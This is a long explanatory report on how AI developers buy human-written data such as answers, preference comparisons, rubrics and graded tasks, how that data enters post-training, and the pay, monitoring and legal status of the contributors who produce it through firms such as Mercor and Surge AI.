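# Paid human data for AI training: how contributors are rewarded and what their data does to models

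## What do AI developers buy from people, and how does it reach the model?

Paid human data is the text, judgments, tasks and recordings that people produce for money so that a company can train or test an AI model. The buyers are mostly developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Contributors are the people who supply the data, whatever their contractual title. Some spend minutes comparing two chatbot answers, while others are lawyers, physicians or programmers who spend hours on one problem. Developers usually reach them through firms such as Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake, on widely varying terms.

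Paid human data is almost certainly a very small share of what a model trains on by volume. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text alone (a token is a word or a piece of one). That total includes web text, code, machine-written text, and prompts and preference data from the later stages of training. A specialist data set may hold a thousand problems. Small sets can still matter because developers use them late, when the model already has a broad command of language.

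### The stages of training

Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, and the developer did not pay them for it. The pretrained model can continue a legal brief or a forum argument, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers use paid contributors mainly in the later stages, called post-training.

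Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Contributors write good answers to prompts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers, token by token.

The next stage runs on preference comparisons. A contributor sees two or more answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. No developer could pay people to read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It assigns each answer a score, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

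$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 2 for A means an 88% chance. Once the scores fit the contributors' choices well enough, the main model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weakness is that the reward model learns whatever predicts the choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up on answer length, formatting quirks and contributors' biases.

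In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, each task is a problem with its own grader, which can be a program that runs tests or another language model that works through a checklist. The model tries the problem many times, and training favours the attempts that score well. This method doesn't need a general model of people's preferences. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, distinguish the task from its environment, which consists of the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons) and the files or software it acts on.

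Developers disclose little about how much paid work goes into each stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 names preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as uses of crowd workers. For the older Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as listing data from labelling services and paid contractors.

### What contributors make

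The simplest thing developers buy is a written answer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes contractors who do the more demanding work of writing full solutions with explanations. For tasks that involve using software, developers buy "gold trajectories", which are human-verified examples of a task completed successfully. One good trajectory is enough to fine-tune on, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in quality. Barber and Denain therefore see fine-tuning as the practical choice when a good solution is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

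Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing one. It also provides less information, because the choice records which answer the contributor preferred but not why.

A rubric records why an answer is good, as a written checklist of what the answer must contain, usually with a weight on each item. A grading model marks each item as met or missed. Gunjal and colleagues note that a problem with one checkable answer is a special case of this, a rubric with a single item. Writing a usable rubric is fiddly. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe the routine at Surge AI, where they work. The rubric writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the grading model agrees. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the model's verdict flips too. One item required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the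 grading model marked down the phrase "his heart", so the writer had to define poetic alliteration.

Studies conflict on whether people need to write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical conversations with either human-written or machine-written rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model scored 34.8% with human-written rubrics, 35.9% with machine-written rubrics based on a reference answer, and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics produced without one. In that experiment, the reference answer seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubric. Mehta and colleagues, whose employer sells human-written rubrics, cite a study that found a gap of roughly 27 points in accuracy between human and machine rubrics.

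A task with a grader is a larger product that several people often build together. For example, engineers might copy a travel website, and a contributor then writes the task (find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for these dates) and the check on the answer. Kourabi and Patel describe the same division of labour in the professions, where finance specialists define the financial tasks and lawyers define the legal ones.

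Contributors also write prompts that make a model fail, which means giving a harmful answer in safety work and a wrong one elsewhere. To train on such a prompt, the developer still needs a good answer or a grader. Task writers look for model failures too, to find problems that are hard enough. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), contributors could run draft tasks on leading models and revise the tasks based on the results.

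Recordings of work or daily life, such as speech, screen captures or video of household chores, matter most for models that handle sound or control machines. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 only on text and images. *APEX-Agents* contains something close to a recording of office work, although it is meant for testing models. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one member playing the customer. They sent emails, did research and built spreadsheets. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, and these files became the setting for 480 tasks.

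### One task, from the lawyer to the weights

One legal task shows the whole path from contributor to model. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,100 law and finance problems, prints it in full. In the task, a police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant. The man filmed the officer on his phone, and the officer arrested him in his driveway. He now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer wants the best strategy for defending the case before trial.

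The rubric has more than twenty items. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the leading appeals-court decision, and 10 for stating that people have a right to record police officers working in public. It earns 8 for recognising that the charge requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law, and 3 for suggesting a talk with the prosecutor before filing a motion. It loses points for mentioning another case, *State v. Gerring*. The score is the sum of the points for all items the answer meets, divided by the sum of all positive points in the rubric. Counting only the four positive items above, which total 31 points, an answer that misses only the point about intent scores 23/31, or 0.74, and one that only suggests talking to the prosecutor scores 3/31, or 0.10. In PRBench, a second expert reviews and edits each task.

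PRBench began as a test, but others have trained models on it. In *RAR^2* (2026), a team from Tencent and three universities used half of PRBench's tasks to train two open models, with 16 attempts per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees spoke of 64 or 128 attempts, so suppose the model attempts the wiretapping problem 64 times. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The grading model checks each answer against each item, giving well over a thousand verdicts in total, and each answer gets a score $r_i$.

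A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of that answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Even a correct citation becomes less likely when it appears in a bad answer, and its value becomes apparent only over many attempts.

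Now suppose the grader gives only 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If 32 of the 64 attempts pass, each pass gets an $A_i$ of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one attempt passes, it gets about +7.9 and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the lawyer's task.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such an empty result as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of passing on each attempt and $G$ is the number of attempts. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, 8 attempts give an empty result 43% of the time, and 64 attempts do so about 0.1% of the time. If it succeeds only once in a hundred tries, even 64 attempts give an empty result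 53% of the time, and each extra attempt uses more computing power.

Partial credit helps with the failures. Mehta and colleagues point out that an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 15, so the model can learn from the difference even when no answer is perfect. But partial credit doesn't always produce a difference. When Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, a graded reward produced some spread in scores in 44% of groups, against 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model still learned nothing from more than half of the groups.

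Subtracting the average also cancels any rubric item that all 64 answers meet or all 64 miss. If the model already cites *Glik* every time, those 10 points have no effect on the weights. Items that vary can also mislead training, because the grading model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR^2*, such unstable items made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Filtering them out raised the smaller model's score on unseen PRBench tasks, excluding the hardest group, from 39.6% to 43.0%.

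### From image labels to rubrics

Large-scale buying of human data began with labels for photographs. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) dates this first era from 2012, when researchers trained the image-recognition model AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs. ImageNet's makers had collected the labels through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for tasks that often take seconds. The language models that followed, starting with BERT in 2018, used internet text instead, which was plentiful and which nobody had to commission.

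Chatbots renewed demand for paid human judgment because someone had to decide which of two fluent answers was better. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and developers have since extended the method to office and professional work. This shifted demand towards people who could write such problems. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes this change at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Crowd work has continued, and Anthropic still listed it in June 2026.

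### What the buyer cannot see

A developer who buys a rubric from a lawyer cannot see whether the lawyer spent an afternoon or ten minutes on it, or had a chatbot write it. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side pays for effort that only the other side can observe. With preference comparisons, the developer cannot see honesty either, because a contributor who clicks at random produces data in the same form as one who reads every word. Language models have made this worse. Santy and colleagues report that contributors use them to get through tasks faster, and a researcher at a young AI company asked Barber and Denain, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

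A contribution's worth depends on the model, so even knowing exactly how much effort went into it would not be enough to determine its value. Barber and Denain's interviewees might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, however well it was written. Pass rates can rise quickly. On the 75 public problems of *ComplexConstraints*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met every criterion on 4.9% of tasks and its successor, GPT-5.5, on 38.7%. A contributor rarely knows which model the work will train, and the developer often learns what the work was worth only after paying for it.

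Both difficulties arise when a contributor pastes in a chatbot's answer. The text is fluent and probably right on the easy points, so a quick check is unlikely to catch it, and the developer has paid for something its own model could have written.

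## Who does the work, and on what terms?

Developers mostly leave the problem of unseen effort to intermediaries, companies that recruit contributors, hand out the work, check it and deliver the data. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 contributors and with managers in the business. By this account, only about half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The intermediaries compete for those contracts and divide the work on each one among hundreds or thousands of people, who usually don't know who the customer is.

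### The intermediaries

Mercor has the best-documented finances. It opened in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. *The work of helping AI destroy work*, published in The Star in August 2026 and reprinted from The New York Times, reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person, across everyone from physicians to people who tag videos. In November 2025 the daily total was just over $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

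In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive claims a much larger workforce, with "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" (Foody, 2026). If about 30,000 people work in a given week, they make up roughly one in 170 of the network, so most of the five million probably signed up or sat an interview and are not working now.

The same announcement, on 10 November 2026, reported a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Some of the money was used to buy shares from employees. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company has not disclosed how much of the round is new capital.

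Mercor's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) passed $2 billion in June. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents that The Information obtained, puts revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91% of that came from developers of general-purpose models. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, which would be about $3.7 million a day at an annual rate of $2 billion.

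Mercor told investors that it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractor pay is still the main direct cost by then, contractors will get less than half of what customers pay. Hourly rates needn't fall, though, because Mercor plans to sell more software environments, which take less labour per sale.

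Figures for the other firms are less complete. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake, a job site for graduates that entered this business in 2025, had reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI in 2025 and $2.2 billion for Turing. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Prolific began by finding participants for academic studies and now finds people for AI developers too. Uber also offers AI training work, some of which requires a PhD.

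An intermediary that depends on a few customers is fragile. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which hackers get in through outside software or services that a company uses. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to Qiezi. The breach "cost it Meta", according to the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Contributors also have reason to worry about breaches, because to get work they consent to a background check and give these firms a recorded interview and a detailed log of what they do on their computers.

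### What the work pays

Advertised pay runs from about the minimum wage to several hundred dollars an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by a job board, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. It takes the median rate that each platform advertises in a field and compares the platforms:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
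|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| English-language work | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Some of the spread exists because the platforms hire in different countries, but it persists among roles open to US residents. For those roles, in a combined category of law, medicine and finance, the median is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For a lawyer, the platform may therefore affect the advertised rate more than the profession does.

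Press coverage tends to focus on the highest rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the going rate for specialists at $100 an hour or more. At the lower end, Dzieza describes a Mercor project for Meta that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag the contents of Instagram videos. One listing for a civil rights attorney may fill only a handful of places, so the median rate across listings is weak evidence of what the typical contributor earns.

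Generalists fall between the two. They need good judgment and clear writing but no licence or doctorate. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) prints a Mercor recruiting email for this group. Generalists write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's general reasoning. Horgan is a well-known science journalist, which gives some idea of whom Mercor approaches for this work.

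The better-paid contributors are often people who have lost other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. Several people Dzieza interviewed blamed AI for the loss of their previous work. One had drafted episodes of a reality television show until the producers began using ChatGPT instead. He then took a job writing a whole science-fiction screenplay for an AI company.

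### What contributors earn

Intermediaries pay the hourly rate only for the hours they count. Contributors are often not paid for applying, taking tests, reading instructions or waiting for tasks, and some projects end early. *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer's first-person account, describes 20 hours of unpaid tests. One project then promised the writer 20 hours a week for two months, but provided 10 hours a week for two weeks before the company cancelled it. The writer was paid for 20 of the roughly 170 hours promised. If the tests are counted against that project alone, the writer earned half the stated hourly rate.

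The only survey figures in this section come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and median paid hours who waits another eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

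A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. More than half of those with a time allowance per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. If they are right, buyers lose out too, because the data they pay for is less accurate.

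Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on the two-thirds figure, and a union's survey may attract people with complaints. The sample also includes people who rate Google's search results as employees of outside contractors. Their terms differ from those of a freelance physician on Mercor or Handshake, so the $15 median doesn't represent the whole market. The survey is better evidence that waiting is common and mostly unpaid in the lower-paid part of the market.

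Some contributors do well. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month, and a chemist who had also found work playing poker and singing for AI projects. Such incomes depend on getting onto one project after another, and most applications fail. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist, applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza calls "not an unusual ratio".

### A typical engagement

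Katya's case shows the usual sequence. A recruiter's post on LinkedIn led her to Mercor, where a voice-only AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her résumé over a webcam. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours, and other contributors then reviewed it. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days later Mercor paused the project, and within days cancelled it.

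The next offer arrived at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. This project had too little work for the number of people on it. When a manager announced new tasks, everyone rushed to finish as many as they could before they ran out. Her third project resembled the first, except that she also had to find prompts that made the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every contributor Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern at Mercor: as projects went on, demands rose, time limits shortened and pay fell.

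Managers called the customer only "the client" and gave each project a codename. Contributors who discover who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement let people describe their work only in general phrases, such as providing expertise "to improve models for a top AI lab". Developers have a plausible reason for this secrecy, since a project reveals what their model is bad at. But the secrecy also keeps pay down. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that contributors can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done.

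The monitoring program, Insightful, records what contributors do on their computers and times it to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Contributors who stop typing for a few minutes are sent a message to check whether they were working. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and stop people from using chatbots.

In at least one case, the time limits encouraged a worker to use chatbots, which the monitoring is meant to prevent. A retail specialist had to write data-dashboard requests that a model would get wrong, and her time allowance per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt unanswerable, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded human. Chris, the former television writer, also turned the program off, but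 he did it to read instructions unpaid, because colleagues who admitted to running over the target time had disappeared from Slack the next day. The buyer's record of hours was wrong in both cases, and in Chris's it understated how long the work took.

Projects end suddenly partly because of how developers use the data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of data from an intermediary, which hires chemists. When the batch is complete, work stops while the developer trains on it and checks the effect. The developer may then want slightly different data. If the new instructions make each task slower and the intermediary's price no longer covers its costs, the intermediary cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. The developer may instead want only organic chemists, have enough data, or have found a cheaper supplier. A senior employee at one large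 data company told Dzieza that developers withhold information from the intermediaries too.

This explains why work stops and starts. Contributors bear the whole cost because intermediaries pay nothing to keep them idle, and with a surplus of approved people, someone always takes a new task at once. The Meta video project is the starkest example. In November 2025 Mercor told contributors that the project was ending because of "scope changes" and removed thousands of them from Slack. It soon invited them to a new project with identical work that paid $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor had also cut off private messages between contributors.

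Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied, without disputing the events, that this is project-based contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Mercor has also said that contractors choose when and how much they work. Mercor is not unusual. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, people often learn they have lost the work only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

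Contributors also make their own work scarcer. A linguist had been producing three or four rubrics a week, each for a question the model failed. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he was lucky to produce one a week. The project ended, and he had been without work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

### Contractor or employee?

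Nearly all of these terms depend on whether contributors are legally classified as independent contractors or employees. In the United States, a company owes independent contractors no overtime, paid leave, breaks, health cover or unemployment insurance. By March 2026, contributors had brought three class actions against Mercor within six months. Similar suits had already been brought against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI was settling. The plaintiffs in all of these suits argue that the companies exert so much control over contributors that they are really employees. One plaintiff says he accepted a project without knowing what it involved, then found he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk deactivation. These are still allegations. If courts accept that contributors are employees, intermediaries could owe back pay for training, waiting and overtime, and would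 have to pay to keep thousands of people on call.

Under federal wage law, workers are employees if they depend economically on the company and contractors if they are in business for themselves. Contributors can turn down work and sign up with several platforms, which suggests independence, but the intermediary sets the rate, the method and the time allowed, and monitors their screens. In November 2026, the US Labor Department issued a new rule on how to weigh such facts. Its direct effect on this work is probably modest. Courts don't have to follow the Department's reading, and even $16 an hour is more than double the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so federal status matters mainly for overtime and uncounted hours.

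State law can be stricter. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that sells training data would find that hard to show. The cut to $16 also put pay on the Meta project below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the new rate, which would be unlawful if they were employees.

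The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It also restricts automated management, and most of those rules protect the genuinely self-employed too. A platform may not collect data while a person isn't working or offering to work. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons, so a data contributor in the EU would not lose their account without explanation. The directive covers work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, but its effect will depend on national enforcement.

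The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, put a convention on platform work on the agenda of its June 2026 conference. Its conventions bind only countries that ratify them, so a contributor could not rely on one until their government ratified it.

All of these laws are weakened by companies' ability to move the work elsewhere. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that Uber needs drivers in a particular city, whereas a data company can recruit wherever people accept lower pay. Video tagging is easier to move than drafting a motion under New Hampshire law. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests union-like organisations that would own data collectively, so that buyers could not play contributors off against each other.

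### Volunteers, recordings and past work

Some projects reward contributors with public credit. In 2023 more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked chat messages for OpenAssistant, which released the data publicly. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of questions written by experts, offered co-authorship of its paper to people whose questions it accepted, alongside cash prizes. Named authors can show the work to future employers, whereas confidentiality agreements forbid most paid contributors from doing so. Credit suits salaried academics better than people who need income from the work.

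Chatbot users contribute data without pay or credit. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. These readers are paid, unlike the users, who may not expect a stranger to see their prompts.

Recordings raise a more serious question of consent than rubrics do, because a voice or a kitchen can identify people. Contributors told Dzieza about recording a staged request for a fitness plan while pots clanged in the background, and about giving financial advice by phone to a series of strangers. Another contributor marked, to the millisecond, when people in such clips started and stopped speaking. Actors in a staged call have agreed to it, but when someone sells recordings of their real calls, the other person may not know, and some US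 states require everyone on a call to consent. Video of household chores can also show children or visitors who signed no consent form.

In a newer trade, companies sell records of work that people have already done. The Paris company OOAK sells real company records for training agents, and Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, reports that it reached $100 million in annualized revenue after raising only $3.7 million. An advantage of real records over the invented offices of *APEX-Agents* is that nobody had to spend days acting them out. But an employer usually owns what its staff write at work, so it can sell their emails, and the staff have no automatic claim to a share. Privacy law may still cover the names of staff and customers. Contributors can also share a company's material without its agreement. Many keep their regular jobs, and Foody acknowledged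 in 2025 that, given the volume of work people submit to Mercor, some of it could expose trade secrets.

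## How do developers pay for what a model lacks?

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a scheme that paid people to find a model's mistakes. The model was a classifier that scored web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could keep their adverts off hateful pages. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. At a classifier error rate of 5%, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless.

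Attenberg and colleagues asked contributors on Mechanical Turk to find web pages that a classifier got wrong despite being sure of its answer, which they call "unknown unknowns". The usual shortcut of checking the pages on which the classifier is least sure finds borderline cases but misses these mistakes. Contributors earned one cent for every five web addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake. Trusted judges decided what a page really contained. Researchers now use the term "adversarial data collection" for asking people for examples that a given model gets wrong.

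In early versions of the scheme, contributors waited minutes or hours for a judge's verdict, so they couldn't tell how they were doing. When the system began to show the classifier's verdict immediately, contributors went for the easiest mistakes, harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers then set up a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had passed, so that the system could reject anything the classifier had clearly flagged. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A contributor earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong with nearly 100% confidence, and less if its confidence was only 75%.

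In the final version, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech, against 9% in a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes that contributors found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because contributors saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they looked at but didn't submit aren't counted. A new classifier trained on some of the mistakes did well on the rest, which suggests that contributors had found whole kinds of page that the original classifier missed.

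### From a gap to an order

Developers of language models also start from failed tests, but a failed test doesn't show what the model lacks. A model that gets an exam question in Yoruba wrong may read Yoruba badly, or it may not know the fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a test covering 91 languages and 86 countries, separates the two by asking every question in both the original language and English. A model that is right only in English probably has trouble with the original language, while one that is wrong in both probably lacks the fact. The four commercial models tested scored 14.5 points lower on average on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional cooking, than on widely documented facts about a place. A developer would need more Yoruba text to fix the language problem, but would need people who know the place to supply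 the missing facts.

Low confidence costs developers less to use as a signal because the model supplies it. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that asks a person to check a photo only when it isn't sure whether the photo shows a cat. As with hate speech, this misses the errors the model makes confidently. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes using software to work out simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. Contributors see one rule at a time and have to find a case that breaks it, which is a much more precise task than finding anything the model gets wrong.

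Sometimes a developer can't use a test to find out what its model lacks, because nobody has written one for the trade. The Information reports that the data company micro1 approached Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and cooling firm with 14 employees in Michigan. He thinks up tedious office tasks that he would like to automate, such as processing suppliers' invoices and running the payroll, then ranks anonymous models on how fast and how accurately they do them. The article's headline gives the price of such data as $150,000 per company. Hogle is a former investment banker who was already testing models on financial work for micro1, so he was easier to reach than a plumber with no such connection would be.

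Low variety is the most awkward gap to turn into an order for new data. A developer can ask a model for the same short story fifty times and count how many versions share a plot or a character's name. If most do, the model lacks variety, even though no single story is wrong. Low variety also hurts reinforcement learning, which depends on differences between attempts. The developer could pay people to write stories unlike the model's own, but then somebody has to judge, without an answer key, whether an unusual story is good or merely odd.

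### Hourly pay and bounties

The simplest way to buy rare knowledge is to pay for the expert's time, but the buyer then bears the risk that the expert finds nothing useful. The linguist in Dzieza's article slowed to about one rubric a week. If he had been paid by the hour and worked the same hours, each rubric would have cost the buyer three or four times as much as before. A fixed fee per accepted rubric would instead have cut his income to a third or a quarter.

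Some companies pay bounties, which are fees for each accepted item. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a 2025 recruiting page from a platform that Scale AI owns, offered up to $318 for a problem that current models could not solve, together with its solution. A contributor who spent four hours on each problem and had one in three accepted at the top price would earn $26.50 an hour, well below what a specialist could ask for hourly work. The start-up Datacurve uses bounties for programming, according to Sacra's *Bounty-Based Coding for Correctness*, a short note on an investor-research site. Datacurve turns problems that models fail into contests for a pool of more than 14,000 engineers and pays only for solutions that pass both automated tests and human review.

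A bounty encourages contributors to be careful, since a sloppy item earns nothing. It also encourages them to look for the easiest item that will pass, as contributors did in the second version of *Beat the Machine*, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the acceptance test.

### What developers pay for a training task

The best public figures on prices for reinforcement learning tasks come from Barber and Denain's 18 interviews. Most people who gave a price put it at $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Companies pay these prices to other companies, so the contributor who writes the task gets only part of the money. The sample is small and anonymous and includes people who sell tasks, so the range is more useful as a rough guide to scale than as a market price.

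Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that buying a task exclusively costs four to five times as much as buying it non-exclusively. That seems about right if the seller could otherwise have sold the task to four or five of the roughly half a dozen companies that buy in bulk. A developer that buys exclusively keeps the task from improving a competitor's model.

Developers often spend more on using a task than on buying it. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that they spend around $2,400 on computing power per task. At that rate, a flawed $200 task could waste twelve times its price, which is a reason to pay for better ones, although Mechanize has an interest in saying so.

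Buyers also specify difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model's true pass rate on a task is 2%, it has about a 73% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts and about a 92% chance in 128. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt for training to reinforce, so the task is worth nothing to the developer for now, however hard the expert worked on it.

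A task that the model never passes may become useful later. One interviewee suggested mixing such tasks with others that the model passes 5% or 30% of the time, since training on the easier ones can help it solve the hardest. But a task with no passes may be impossible because of a missing file or a broken grader. One founder would therefore accept a pass rate of zero only if a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

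### Two tests that paid for difficulty

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are tests for measuring models, not training sets, so a question that every model failed was immediately useful. Both paid contributors for difficulty, but on quite different terms.

GPQA, published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Question writers earned bonuses based on how other people answered, regardless of what a model did. They earned one when other experts in the field reached the same answer, which guards against wrong or ambiguous answers. They earned another when skilled people from other fields got the question wrong even with web search, which guards against questions that anyone could look up.

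Researchers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026). For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed Diamond's 198 questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. One of the original checkers had already expressed doubt about several of the seven. The 2026 audit's statistical screen for suspect answer keys flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. The stronger models agreed on a different answer from the key for these six, but the keys could still be right because the writers had designed the wrong options to look plausible.

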